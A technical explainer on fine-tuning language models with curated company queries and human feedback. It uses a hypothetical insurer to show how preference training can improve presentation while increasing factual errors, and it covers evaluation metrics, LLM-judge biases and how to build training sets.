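# Fine-tuning language models on curated company queries with human feedback, and what it does for factual reliability

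## How a company adapts a language model to its own questions

Fine-tuning means further training an existing language model on far fewer examples than it was first trained on. Companies use it to adapt a general-purpose model to their own tasks, such as answering customers or sorting claims. Usually, the company first trains the model to imitate sample answers to a chosen set of queries, then trains it again on people's judgements of which answers are better.

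A hypothetical insurer has an assistant on its website, and a customer asks it how many days they have to cancel their policy. The insurer's current terms allow 21 days from the day the policy documents arrive. Its older terms allowed 30, a number that still appears in thousands of archived emails, and most other insurers in this example allow 14. The assistant has to answer 21, even though its training data may include text with the other two numbers.

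### Tokens, weights and pretraining

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed list. For Olmo 3, a model whose data and code the Allen Institute for AI has made public, the list has about 100,000 entries, according to Kasy (2027), in *Foundations of machine learning*, a set of lecture slides. Given some text, the model computes for every token on the list the probability that it comes next. To answer a query, the software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, has the model compute the probabilities afresh, and carries on until it draws a special token that ends the answer. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a query *x* is therefore a product with one factor per token:

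$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *θ* stands for the weights, the numbers that turn the text so far into probabilities for the next token. Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. The model computes these probabilities without looking anything up. When the insurer's assistant has written "You have", a number needs to come next, and the weights alone determine how likely 14, 21 and 30 each are.

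Pretraining sets the values of the model's weights. The developer runs the model over a large body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. Olmo 3 was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, code and papers, then another 100 billion chosen for mathematics, code and reasoning, then 50 billion from long documents. Training reduces the log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If that token is "14", the loss is 0.69 when the model gave it a probability of 0.5 and 3.0 when the probability was 0.05.

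Kasy points out that the true distribution of the text minimizes this loss. This matters a great deal for factual reliability, because the loss measures how well the model predicts the text, not whether the text is true. If 60 percent of the insurance pages that reach a certain point in a sentence continue with 14, then a perfectly pretrained model gives 14 a probability of 60 percent at that point. The model does learn a vast number of facts this way, since a model that has encoded Paris as the capital can predict sentences about France more easily. But it stores those facts as tendencies spread over billions of weights, with no dependable record of which page a fact came from or when it stopped being true. The insurer's own terms may have appeared only once in several trillion tokens, or not at all.

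According to Kasy, all stages of training, including fine-tuning, choose the parameters *θ* of the same model. Fine-tuning therefore changes the model's probabilities somewhat, but does not store the company's knowledge separately from the rest.

Training often leaves most of the model's weights unchanged. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* describes a service that uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra numbers that act as a correction to them. Google offers both LoRA and full fine-tuning for open models such as Llama 3.1. According to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*, LoRA costs less and needs less data, but full fine-tuning can reach higher quality.

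### The model a company starts from

A model that has only been pretrained, called a base model, continues text. Given the customer's question about cancelling, it may well produce four more questions, because questions like that tend to appear in lists on the web. To make the model answer questions, the developer trains it further, in a stage called post-training. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, names three methods: supervised fine-tuning, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. The resulting model follows instructions, keeps track of a conversation and stops when its answer is complete.

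Commercial fine-tuning mostly starts with a model already trained to follow instructions. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists seven versions of Meta's Llama that customers can fine-tune, and all seven are "Instruct" versions, which Meta has already trained this way. The one Llama on Microsoft's list is also an Instruct version. These lists don't measure customer demand, but limited resources are a clear reason to start with such a model. Lambert argues that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly moving out of reach for lack of resources, and an insurer is even less able to do it than the researchers Lambert has in mind. If the insurer starts with a finished assistant, it needs very few examples. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for developers, reports improvements from 50 to 100 examples and recommends starting with 50.

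The convenience has a price. A model that already follows instructions arrives with habits of its own, such as how firmly it asserts things and when it declines to answer, and it acquired those habits from somebody else's sample answers and somebody else's graders. The company's training goes on top. (A warning about vocabulary: OpenAI and Microsoft use "base model" for whatever model a customer starts from, including ones that have long since learned to follow instructions.)

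### The steps in order

For the insurer, the whole job runs like this:

1. It collects queries, mostly real ones from chat logs and emails, and picks out a set that covers what customers ask.
2. Staff who know the terms write the answer that each query ought to get. For the cancellation question they write that the customer has 21 days from the day the documents arrive.
3. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of those answers, token by token. The loss is the same log loss as in pretraining, except that only the tokens of the answer count toward it.
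4. The tuned model now produces two answers to the same query, and a reviewer marks the better one. The insurer gathers many such judgements.
5. A second round of training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answer that reviewers prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model first learns to score answers as the reviewers would, and the assistant then trains toward high scores. Newer methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) train on the pairs of answers directly.
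6. The insurer tests the result on queries that it kept out of the training set, against the model it started from.
7. It puts the new model on the website.
8. Customers ask things nobody thought of, the terms change, and the insurer goes back to the first step.

The sequence goes back to InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI described in 2022. OpenAI trained it first on people's sample answers, then against a reward model fitted to their rankings. ChatGPT followed the same plan, and Zhou (2026), in *Build Your Own Post-training Pipeline*, still teaches the same three steps: supervised fine-tuning, reward model training, and proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm used in the last step.

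Testing comes sixth on the list, but the insurer should prepare for it before any training. OpenAI's guide tells developers to invest in fine-tuning only after they have a reliable way to tell whether the tuned model beats the original. It also tells them to hold back test data from the same collection as the training examples, with roughly the same mix of queries and answers. This allows a fair comparison on the questions the company thought to collect, but it won't catch an error that runs through the whole collection. If the staff member who wrote the cancellation answers worked from the old terms, the training set and the test set both contain 30, and a model that gives that outdated figure passes the test.

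Repetition is built into the commercial services as well. Microsoft calls it continuous fine-tuning: the model from the last round becomes the starting model for the next, with new examples. Suppose the insurer cuts its cancellation period to 14 days next spring. Every sample answer with 21 in it goes out of date that morning, and so does whatever the weights took from those answers. (Retrieval, which fetches the current terms when the question arrives and puts them in the model's input, avoids that particular problem.)

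### Buying the work at the end of 2026

For years a company could do a good part of this by uploading a file to OpenAI. OpenAI is now phasing out that option, and its *Deprecations* gives the timetable. On 7 May 2026 OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform to organizations that had never used it. On 2 July it stopped accepting new training jobs from organizations that had not run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. From 6 January 2027 even active customers cannot start new jobs.

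Models that customers have already tuned keep running until OpenAI retires the base model. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano. It recommends replacing them with newer models, which lack the customer's tuning.

The large cloud companies still sell fine-tuning. Microsoft is the nearest substitute, since it hosts OpenAI's models. As of May 2026, it offered supervised fine-tuning for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions, and DPO for all of those except GPT-4o mini. For the reasoning model o4-mini, it offered reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a grader scores each answer and training raises the scores. A Microsoft employee who posts as davevoutila (2026) wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that hundreds of customers had processed trillions of tokens with tuned versions of those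 two models. These figures measure use rather than the quality of the answers.

AWS's *Customize your model to improve its performance for your use case* lists three methods for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models. They are supervised fine-tuning; reinforcement fine-tuning, where the customer defines the function that scores the answers; and distillation, where a smaller model learns from sample answers written by a larger one. Amazon charges for training by the number of tokens in the data times the number of passes over it, plus a monthly fee for storing the model. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) announced that SageMaker AI, Amazon's broader machine-learning platform, had extended supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO) and reinforcement fine-tuning to 12 more models, the largest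 of which is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

Google has been the most active company recently. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* list general availability of supervised fine-tuning for three Gemini 3 models on 19 October 2026 and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November. Since September, customers have also been able to try reinforcement learning in the platform's web console, using a reward that they write in Python or take from another model. Customers can train on human judgements through a product called preference tuning, for which they upload queries that each have one preferred and one rejected answer. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* strongly recommends supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers first, usually for one or two passes over the data. This follows the same order as the 2022 recipe but doesn't use a reward model.

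The methods that Microsoft, Amazon and Google list use pairs of answers to capture human preferences, and they run reinforcement learning against a grader that the customer supplies. A company that wants the original arrangement, which uses a reward model fitted to its own reviewers' judgements, has to build the reward model itself.

The insurer can fine-tune an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Specialist firms rent out the infrastructure. Together AI's *Together Post-Training*, for example, advertises supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the Chinese models Qwen, GLM and Kimi, with the customer owning the result. Ownership is appealing after OpenAI's withdrawal because no supplier can retire a model stored on the insurer's own disks.

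Whichever supplier it picks, the insurer will probably not be tuning the best model available. The models that OpenAI's guide lists for supervised fine-tuning date from April 2025. The only Anthropic model on Amazon's list, Claude 3 Haiku, is from March 2024. Google comes closest, but its tuning announcements this autumn cover the Flash models of the Gemini 3 generation, and Gemini 4 has been on sale since October. So a company needs to know how accurate its tuned model is compared with the newest untuned model, as well as with the same model before tuning.

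### What the training is supposed to improve

Suppliers are vague about what fine-tuning teaches a model. Microsoft's *From model choice to your durable advantage*, published in November 2026, describes customers who want to turn their data, expertise and feedback into a lasting advantage. In its guide, OpenAI promises a model that "more reliably produces your desired style and content", without distinguishing between the two. The guide is more careful in listing the best uses of supervised fine-tuning: classification, nuanced translation, output in a specific format, and correcting failures to follow instructions. The list does not include teaching the model new facts.

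In its 2023 report on GPT-4, quoted in Lambert's talk, OpenAI credited post-training with better results on measures of factuality. If post-training had that effect on GPT-4, a company might reasonably hope that a smaller amount would also improve its own model's factuality.

Fine-tuning examples can change a model's style without teaching it new facts. Microsoft's documentation includes a training file with ten examples for a chatbot that is supposed to be both factual and sarcastic. In one, a user asks which ocean is the biggest, and the chatbot names the Pacific, then adds a sarcastic remark about small ponds. Any model Microsoft lists for fine-tuning could already name the Pacific, so the examples can only teach it to be sarcastic.

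The starting model, however, very likely doesn't contain the insurer's 21-day figure. A customer who reads "You have 14 days" in a courteous sentence in the house style cannot tell that training improved the wording without correcting the number. Does training a model on a company's own queries and its reviewers' preferences make the answers more accurate, or only better presented?

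## Telling factual reliability apart from style

To answer that question, the insurer has to measure accuracy and presentation separately. Suppose it runs its assistant on the same 200 customer questions before and after a round of training, and staff grade every answer as right, wrong or declined. Reviewers also compare the old and new answers side by side and prefer the new one 65 percent of the time.

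| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 120 | 122 |
| Wrong | 50 | 70 |
| Declined | 30 | 8 |
| Accuracy over all questions | 60% | 61% |
| Accuracy over attempted questions | 70.6% | 63.5% |
| Wrong answers, out of all questions | 25% | 35% |
| Abstention rate | 15% | 4% |

The new version gives a wrong answer to 20 more customers in every 200. The insurer would miss this if it looked only at overall accuracy and the reviewers' votes, which both favor the new version. If the assistant's other answers stayed the same, it attempted 22 questions that it used to decline and got 2 of them right.

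### Right, wrong and declined

OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes a test of short factual questions that uses the same three grades. With *c* correct answers, *i* incorrect ones and *a* abstentions, the basic quantities are:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+i+a} \qquad \text{accuracy over attempts} = \frac{c}{c+i} \qquad \text{abstention rate} = \frac{a}{c+i+a}$$

A model can raise either accuracy figure without any gain in factual knowledge. Guessing raises accuracy over all questions because a correct guess earns a point and a wrong one scores no lower than declining to answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that developers optimize models for tests scored this way, which helps confident falsehoods persist through post-training.

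Declining more questions can raise a model's accuracy on the ones it attempts. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained models with five methods meant to make them more factual. With one of these methods, FLAME, accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions rose from 18.1 to 21.5 percent, but accuracy on all questions fell from 3.4 to 3.2 percent. The share of questions the model declined rose from 81 to 85 percent.

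*Towards Lightweight Reliability* (2026) combines the two accuracy figures into their harmonic mean, 2*c*/(2*c* + 2*i* + *a*). In the insurer's example, this mean drops only from 64.9 to 62.2 percent even though the assistant makes 40 percent more mistakes, so the raw counts are more useful.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 24 percent of the questions right and 75 percent wrong, and declined to answer 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and declined 52 percent. The older model scored slightly higher on accuracy but gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

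The new version gives 2 more right answers than the old one, but also 20 more wrong ones. If declining to answer counts as zero, the insurer should prefer the old version whenever a wrong answer does more than a tenth as much harm as a right answer does good. Wrong deadlines for cancelling insurance surely do much more harm than that.

### Hallucination and calibration

People use "hallucination" both for fluent statements that are false and for fluent statements that the supplied documents do not support. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) calls the first factuality errors and the second faithfulness errors. A statement can have either error without the other. If the insurer's retrieval system mistakenly fetches the old terms, which give 30 days instead of the current 21, the answer "30 days" is faithful to the document but false, while "21 days" is true but unsupported.

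Published hallucination rates also use different denominators, so a supplier's rate means little unless the supplier states which one it used. OpenAI divides wrong answers by all questions, which gives 25 and 35 percent in the insurer's example. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a current benchmark of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, divides them by all answers that were not correct, which gives 62.5 and 89.7 percent for the same assistant. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), the rate covers only questions that the model should have declined, and a correct refusal counts toward accuracy.

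The most accurate model on a benchmark may not have the lowest hallucination rate. On Artificial Analysis' list, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68 percent, while Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent.

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Suppose the assistant attaches a confidence of 90 percent to 80 of its answers. About 72 should then be right. If only 60 are, the assistant is overconfident by 15 points at that level. A common summary sorts the *N* answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gaps, weighting each group *b* by its size *n*:

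$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{share right}_b - \text{mean confidence}_b\,\bigr|$$

A model can have a low calibration error without being accurate. If it assigns 60 percent confidence to every answer and gets 60 percent of them right, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence scores don't help identify the wrong answers.

### Answers with many claims

When a customer asks how to cancel, a useful answer covers the deadline, the refund, the fee and where to write. Such an answer can be partly right, so graders split it into separate checkable claims. If it contains *T* claims and the evidence supports *S* of them, then:

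$$P = \frac{S}{T} \qquad R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right) \qquad F_1@K = \begin{cases}\dfrac{2PR_K}{P+R_K} & \text{if } S>0\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } S=0\end{cases}$$

*P* is factual precision, and *R* at *K* is a rough measure of recall, where *K* is the number of supported claims needed for full recall. If *K* is 12, an answer with 10 claims, 8 of them supported, has a precision of 0.8, a recall of 0.67 and an F1@K of 0.73. An answer with only three claims, all supported, has perfect precision, but its recall is 0.25 and its F1@K is 0.4.

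*K* is the weak point of this formula. *VERISCORE* (2024), which introduced a widely used scoring program, sets *K* to the median number of claims per answer across all the models tested. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) criticizes this choice as semi-arbitrary and reports the plain count *S* instead. However, true but irrelevant claims also raise *S*.

A company can do better, because it knows what a good answer to its own questions must contain. Its staff list the necessary facts for each question, and coverage is the share of those facts that the answer includes. *Beyond Precision* (2026) measures recall in a similar way, against a list of relevant facts drawn from retrieved documents.

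Raters also need to grade groundedness, meaning whether the supplied documents support an answer, separately from correctness. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a policy assistant for students that answers from retrieved text. On a scale from 0 to 2, human raters gave its answers 1.63 for groundedness but only 1.24 for correctness. A team that measured only groundedness would have thought the assistant was much better than it was.

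### What counts as style

Style is whatever can change in an answer without changing its claims: length, tone, layout and confidence of wording. A reader can apply this definition by listing and comparing the claims in two answers, though this is harder in some cases. In a simple case, "You have 21 days from the day your documents arrive" makes the same claim as a cheerful version with the number in bold and an offer of further help.

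"I believe you have 21 days" makes the same claim about the terms as "You have 21 days", so in a single answer the hedge is a matter of style. Across 200 answers, hedging may also be a matter of calibration. If the assistant's hedged answers are wrong more often than its firm ones, the customer can treat a hedge as a warning. If it hedges everything equally, the hedges are only style. "Usually 21 days" changes the claim itself, because it means that some policies have a different period.

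A refusal such as "I can't confirm that, please call us" contains no claims about the terms, so its precision is zero divided by zero and evaluators must choose how to score it. That choice can dominate the results. Amatya and colleagues scored refusals as zero, and leaving them out would have raised one method's precision on one dataset from 10 to 78 percent. It is safer to count refusals separately and check whether each was warranted. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) measures how often a model answers when it should decline and how often it declines a question that it has shown it can answer.

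Suppose customers read "You have 21 days," but the 21 days do not apply to travel policies shorter than a month. The answer is true but incomplete for a customer with home insurance and false for one with a two-week travel policy, so the grader needs to know who is asking. An editor who cuts the exception to make the answer snappier has changed its content, even if they only meant to change its style.

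If the assistant writes "21 days (clause 4.2)" but the period is in clause 7.1, the number is correct and the citation is wrong. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) graded answers and references separately for seven systems that answered questions about the EU AI Act. The systems gave more wrong answers to harder questions, but their rate of wrong references did not correlate with difficulty. So the insurer cannot infer the quality of the citations from the quality of the answers. To grade citations, the insurer could borrow the categories in *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025), a study of life-cycle assessment in which experts marked each cited source as correct and relevant, nonexistent, real but irrelevant, or impossible to check.

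Graders can separate style from claims more cleanly than training can. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for tone also reduced reliability.

### Why win rates and model judges mix the two

A win rate is the share of side-by-side comparisons that one version wins. Each vote gives one overall verdict, which can rest on any mixture of reasons. A reviewer without the insurer's terms can see that an answer is friendly but not that its deadline is wrong. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French voting site for chatbots, also points out that public rankings measure preference and do not directly measure factual accuracy.

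Developers often replace the reviewers with a second language model, known as an LLM judge, which reads both answers and picks one. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that length sways these judges. AlpacaEval gives a model 805 instructions and has a GPT-4 judge compare its answers with those of a baseline model. The researchers compared a version of GPT-4 with itself, so its win rate with the standard prompt was 50 percent by construction. It won 22.9 percent of comparisons when asked to be concise and 64.3 percent when asked for as much detail as possible. One sentence in the prompt, with no training, raised the win rate almost to the 65 percent in the insurer's example.

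Their correction fits a regression to the judge's verdicts:

$$\Pr(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Bigl(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\frac{\text{len}_m-\text{len}_b}{\text{sd}}}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Bigr)$$

Here *σ* is the logistic function, *m* the model under test, *b* the baseline, sd the standard deviation of the length differences, and *γ* the difficulty of instruction *x*. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of the win rate at equal length. After the correction, the concise version scored 41.9 percent and the detailed version 51.6 percent. Dubois and colleagues also found that the corrected ranking agreed better with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous answers. But this agreement validates the correction against people's preferences, not factual accuracy,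 and a well-worded false answer of the right length can still win.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, directly compared how changes in facts and style affect a judge's scores. They took one model's answers on another judge-based benchmark, altered them in one respect at a time and had GPT-4o mini judge them again. Changing one important fact in every answer lowered the score by 13 percent, compressing the answers lowered it by 63 percent, and a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96 percent. Nothing justifies penalizing sarcasm seven times as heavily as a factual error. The light penalty for the error is itself hard to defend when the customer asked about that fact, though it could be defended for one error in a long answer that is otherwise sound.

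Those judges are old now, and later studies give a more mixed picture. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) had five models from 2024 and 2025 judge pairs of answers with identical content, one in plain prose and one with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the formatted answer minus the share for the plain one. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who judged 30 of the pairs chose the formatted answer 57 percent of the time, so readability probably doesn't explain the models' strongest preferences.

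Length bias varied more across judges. Using padded answers, Soumik measured a bias toward the longer answer of 0.44 for Llama 3.3 and 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, which means it favored the shorter answer. A company therefore can't apply the same length correction to every judge.

The more recent experiment, *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026), had model judges choose between a correct, plainly worded answer and a wrong one presented more attractively. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer 99 percent of the time when the wrong one was assertive, 97.6 percent when it had professional formatting, and 78.8 percent when it included invented citations. The smaller Gemma 4 26B scored 51 percent against invented citations, about the same as chance. The assertive and invented-citation tests both used questions from TruthfulQA, a public test of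 common misconceptions, so ignorance of the subject can't explain much of the gap between Claude's scores on them. Adding a warning about false authority to the judge's prompt raised the invented-citation scores to 90.6 percent for Claude and 74.8 percent for Gemma.

Strong judges have thus become hard to mislead with tone and layout, at least on questions they can answer themselves. But a judge that has never seen the insurer's terms has no basis for choosing between a cancellation period of 21 and one of 30, so it decides on other differences between the answers. An official-looking clause cited in one answer may well determine the verdict.

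### A test that separates the two

The insurer starts with questions it kept out of training. Somebody who did not write the sample answers checks each reference answer against the current terms. For every question, the test set records the correct answer, the clause, any exceptions the answer must mention, and whether the assistant should decline. This checking is worthwhile because test sets can contain errors. OpenAI estimates that about 3 percent of SimpleQA's questions are faulty. At that rate, a set of 200 would contain about six faulty questions, while the new version gained only two right answers.

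The starting model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the model after training on preferences then answer the same questions with the same instructions. The newest untuned model should answer them too. Comparing only the first and last models can lead evaluators to credit the wrong stage. When Amatya and colleagues tested each method's supervised stage separately, they found that the step after it changed accuracy on short questions by at most 0.7 points.

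The next step is blind grading. Someone splits the answers into claims, strips out the greetings and formatting, removes the version labels and shuffles the claims. Graders mark each claim against the terms, and mark citations separately. They need the whole answer only to judge coverage and refusals. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for grading claim by claim. The researchers corrupted correct answers to four increasing degrees, and a program that compared individual claims with the reference tracked the damage better than LLM judges did.

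An LLM judge can do part of the marking if it has the verified answer, though it then tends to err by being too strict. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judging 624 answers against reference answers produced 5 lenient errors and 66 strict ones, the latter mostly where the references were incomplete. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of questions about Korean statutes, the judge agreed with people 88.3 percent of the time and tended to mark answers down for giving more detail than a short official answer. People should therefore recheck the rejected answers first. The judge in *Unjamming Deferrals* worked from the retrieved text and was more lenient than people, giving 1.44 for correctness where they gave 1.24.

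The insurer should measure preference separately, using pairs of answers of similar length. A workable rule from *Style over Substance* (2026), an audit of preference tests for descriptions of emotions, is that the lengths in characters should differ by less than 15 percent of the longer answer. Length can have a large effect on which answer people prefer. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the better answers won 70.3 percent of human comparisons, but 43.7 percent after the researchers reversed which answer was longer. Matching by length also discards pairs in which one answer is longer because it includes an exception, so the insurer should report the unmatched win rate beside the matched one. Neither rate should count as evidence of accuracy.

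Finally, the insurer has to check whether the differences could be chance. Both versions answered the same questions, so the appropriate test is McNemar's, which uses only the questions whose grade changed. Suppose 20 answers became wrong and none stopped being wrong. Chance would produce a split that lopsided about once in 500,000 tries. If 60 became wrong and 40 stopped being wrong, the totals in the table would be the same, but chance would produce a gap at least that large about 6 percent of the time. In either case, the rise from 120 to 122 right answers could easily be chance.

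If the extra wrong answers first appear after supervised fine-tuning, the insurer should start by checking its sample answers. If they appear only after the preference stage, it should look at what its reviewers rewarded.

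## Building the set of queries and sample answers, and training on it

Supervised fine-tuning makes a model more likely to write whatever its sample answers contain, right or wrong, so most of the work on accuracy comes before training. Suppose the insurer has 40,000 customer queries from the past year and wants about 1,000 query-answer pairs.

### From chat logs to query-answer pairs

The first step is to choose the queries. Microsoft's *Unlocking business value with fine-tuning*, a guide for business customers, recommends copying the mix of real traffic, so that a question that makes up 90 percent of queries also makes up 90 percent of the training set, while still covering edge cases. Random sampling roughly reproduces the mix but can miss rare questions. A random sample of 1,000 queries has a 37 percent chance of missing a question that one customer in a thousand asks. The insurer can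 sort its queries by topic, draw at random within each topic, and set a minimum number for rare questions where a mistake is expensive.

Staff then remove names, addresses and policy numbers. The answers need the most care, because a model trained to write a customer's address can repeat it to somebody else. Invented names work better as replacements than a tag such as NAME, because the assistant learns to write the tag to customers.

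Past replies also contain facts that nobody could work out from the query. The employee who wrote "Your refund will be £84" had the customer's file open. The model gets only the query, so training on this pair teaches it to make up refund amounts. The insurer should either add the figure to the model's input or rewrite the answer to explain where customers can find it.

Some queries, such as whether premiums will rise next year, can't be answered from the terms. They belong in the set too, with sample answers that acknowledge this and give a phone number to call. If every sample answer is confident, the training data has no examples of declining to answer, and the abstention rate may well fall, as it did in the 200-question test.

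For each pair, the insurer records the clause that supports the answer, the version of the terms, and the date someone checked the answer. When the cancellation period drops to 14 days, a search for the clause finds every pair that needs correcting. Whether the answer itself should cite the clause depends on whether the model's input includes the terms. If it does, the model can copy the clause number. Otherwise the model has to recall the number and may get it wrong.

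Finally, the insurer sets aside a validation set of pairs for choosing settings during training, and a test set that it doesn't use until the end. It should keep all the wordings of one question in the same set. If the fifteen wordings of the cancellation question were split between the training and test sets, a model could answer the test versions from memory. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, a study of a ticket-sorting model at Intel, removed test items whose exact text also appeared in the training data, but did not search for near-duplicates. It also helps to mark the test questions whose facts appear in a training answer, because a gain on those alone means much less than a gain on all the questions.

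### Who writes the answers

The insurer can ask experts to write the answers, reuse past staff replies, or have a stronger model generate them.

Experts are slow and expensive, but they know about the exception for short travel policies. Past replies cost almost nothing and cover the questions customers ask, but they are the worst source for dates and numbers. Many still give the old figure of 30 days, and a model learns the mix of numbers in its fine-tuning data just as it does in pretraining.

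A stronger model writes fluently and consistently, but it lacks the insurer's terms unless somebody puts them in its prompt. In the usual procedure, as OpenAI describes it, developers improve the large model's prompt until its answers do well on the company's tests, save the answers that meet the criteria, and train a smaller model on them. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, added a revision loop when they built training sets for four customers of their employer, Baseten. A model drafts an answer, an evaluator grades it and explains what is wrong, and the model revises until the answer passes. This removes contradictions between sample answers but leaves errors the evaluator can't detect.

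Khan and Misri's study had the same limit. A language model wrote messages to fit given labels, then chose a label for each message without seeing the intended one. They kept only the messages for which the two labels matched, but this check can't catch a mistake that the model makes both times. A model from another family still disagreed with 3.5 percent of the labels in the test data.

When a query has several candidate answers, *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) proposes keeping the one to which the starting model assigns the highest probability. That rule is dangerous for facts specific to one company. If an insurer allows 21 days but most others allow 14, the starting model will likely assign "14" a higher probability, and the rule would select the wrong answer. The rule makes sense only for choosing among answers that somebody has already checked.

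O'Neill and colleagues did not compare their refined drafts with answers written by people, so we have no measurement of which are better. A sensible compromise is to have a strong model draft answers from the current terms and have staff who know those terms check every number and condition.

### The loss, token by token

The training software joins each query to its sample answer and runs the model over the whole text. If the joined text has tokens *z*, and *m* is 1 for tokens of the answer and 0 for tokens of the query, the loss is the average negative log-probability of the answer tokens:

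$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\frac{\sum_{t} m_t \,\ln \pi_\theta(z_t \mid z_{<t})}{\sum_{t} m_t}$$

The formula leaves out the query's tokens because the insurer doesn't need the model to write like its customers. The model still takes the query as input, since the probability of every answer token depends on it.

The first three tokens of the sample answer are "You have 21", and the starting model might give them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1.

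| Token | Probability *p* | Loss, −ln *p* | Share of the loss | 1 − *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | 0.5 | 0.69 | 21.5% | 0.5 |
| have | 0.8 | 0.22 | 6.9% | 0.2 |
| 21 | 0.1 | 2.30 | 71.5% | 0.9 |

The mean loss is 1.07, and the number of days accounts for about 72 percent of it, so training pushes hardest on the fact the model does not know. The last column measures that push more directly. The model gives every token a raw score before computing probabilities, and the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is *p* − 1. By this measure, the number of days gets 0.9 of a total of 1.6, or 56 percent.

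In a longer answer, the number accounts for less of the loss. If it is one of 40 tokens and the other 39 each have a probability of 0.8, its share falls to 21 percent. The average loss then mostly measures wording, so the insurer could see a large drop in loss while the model still got the number wrong.

As in pretraining, the loss does not depend on whether the sample answer is true. If the sample answer gave 30 days and the model assigned "30" a probability of 0.1, every figure in the table would be the same.

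### Learning rate, epochs and overfitting

Training works through the pairs in small batches. After each batch it changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$$

The learning rate *η* sets the size of the change. Optimizers such as AdamW also rescale the change for each weight. An epoch is one pass over the training set. With 1,000 pairs in batches of 16, an epoch takes 63 steps.

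O'Neill and colleagues tested these settings on models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. For full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, the best learning rate was near 0.00003. For LoRA it was 0.001 at every size, and using that value everywhere worked almost as well as tuning it for each case. At 0.003, training became unstable, and the largest Llama model often ended up worse than before training.

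Training for too many epochs leads to overfitting, where the model memorizes the training pairs and does worse on new queries. With 5,000 examples, the validation loss reached its minimum by about two epochs in every run and then climbed. By eight epochs, it had risen 40 to 120 percent on the harder tasks. However, an LLM judge's scores on the customer's task did not get worse. This is likely because an overfitted model puts nearly all its probability on one wording, which raises the loss but doesn't lower the judge's scores.

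Longer training weakened instruction-following. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows simple, checkable instructions, untuned models with 8 billion weights scored 0.78. One of them, Qwen3-8B, scored 0.73 after two epochs of full fine-tuning on a customer-support dataset and 0.34 after eight. An assistant trained for that long might ignore an instruction added later, such as "do not quote a deadline for travel policies".

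Training on 10,000 different examples gave a lower validation loss than training on 5,000 examples for twice as many passes. The loss was lower in all 12 comparisons, by 16 percent on average.

Neither the loss nor the judged score measures how many facts the model gets wrong. O'Neill and colleagues also acknowledge that the judge applied the same criteria that the training answers had been refined to meet. The insurer should therefore grade answers as right, wrong or declined after each epoch. This is easy because OpenAI's service saves a copy of the model after each of the last three epochs.

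### Low-rank adapters

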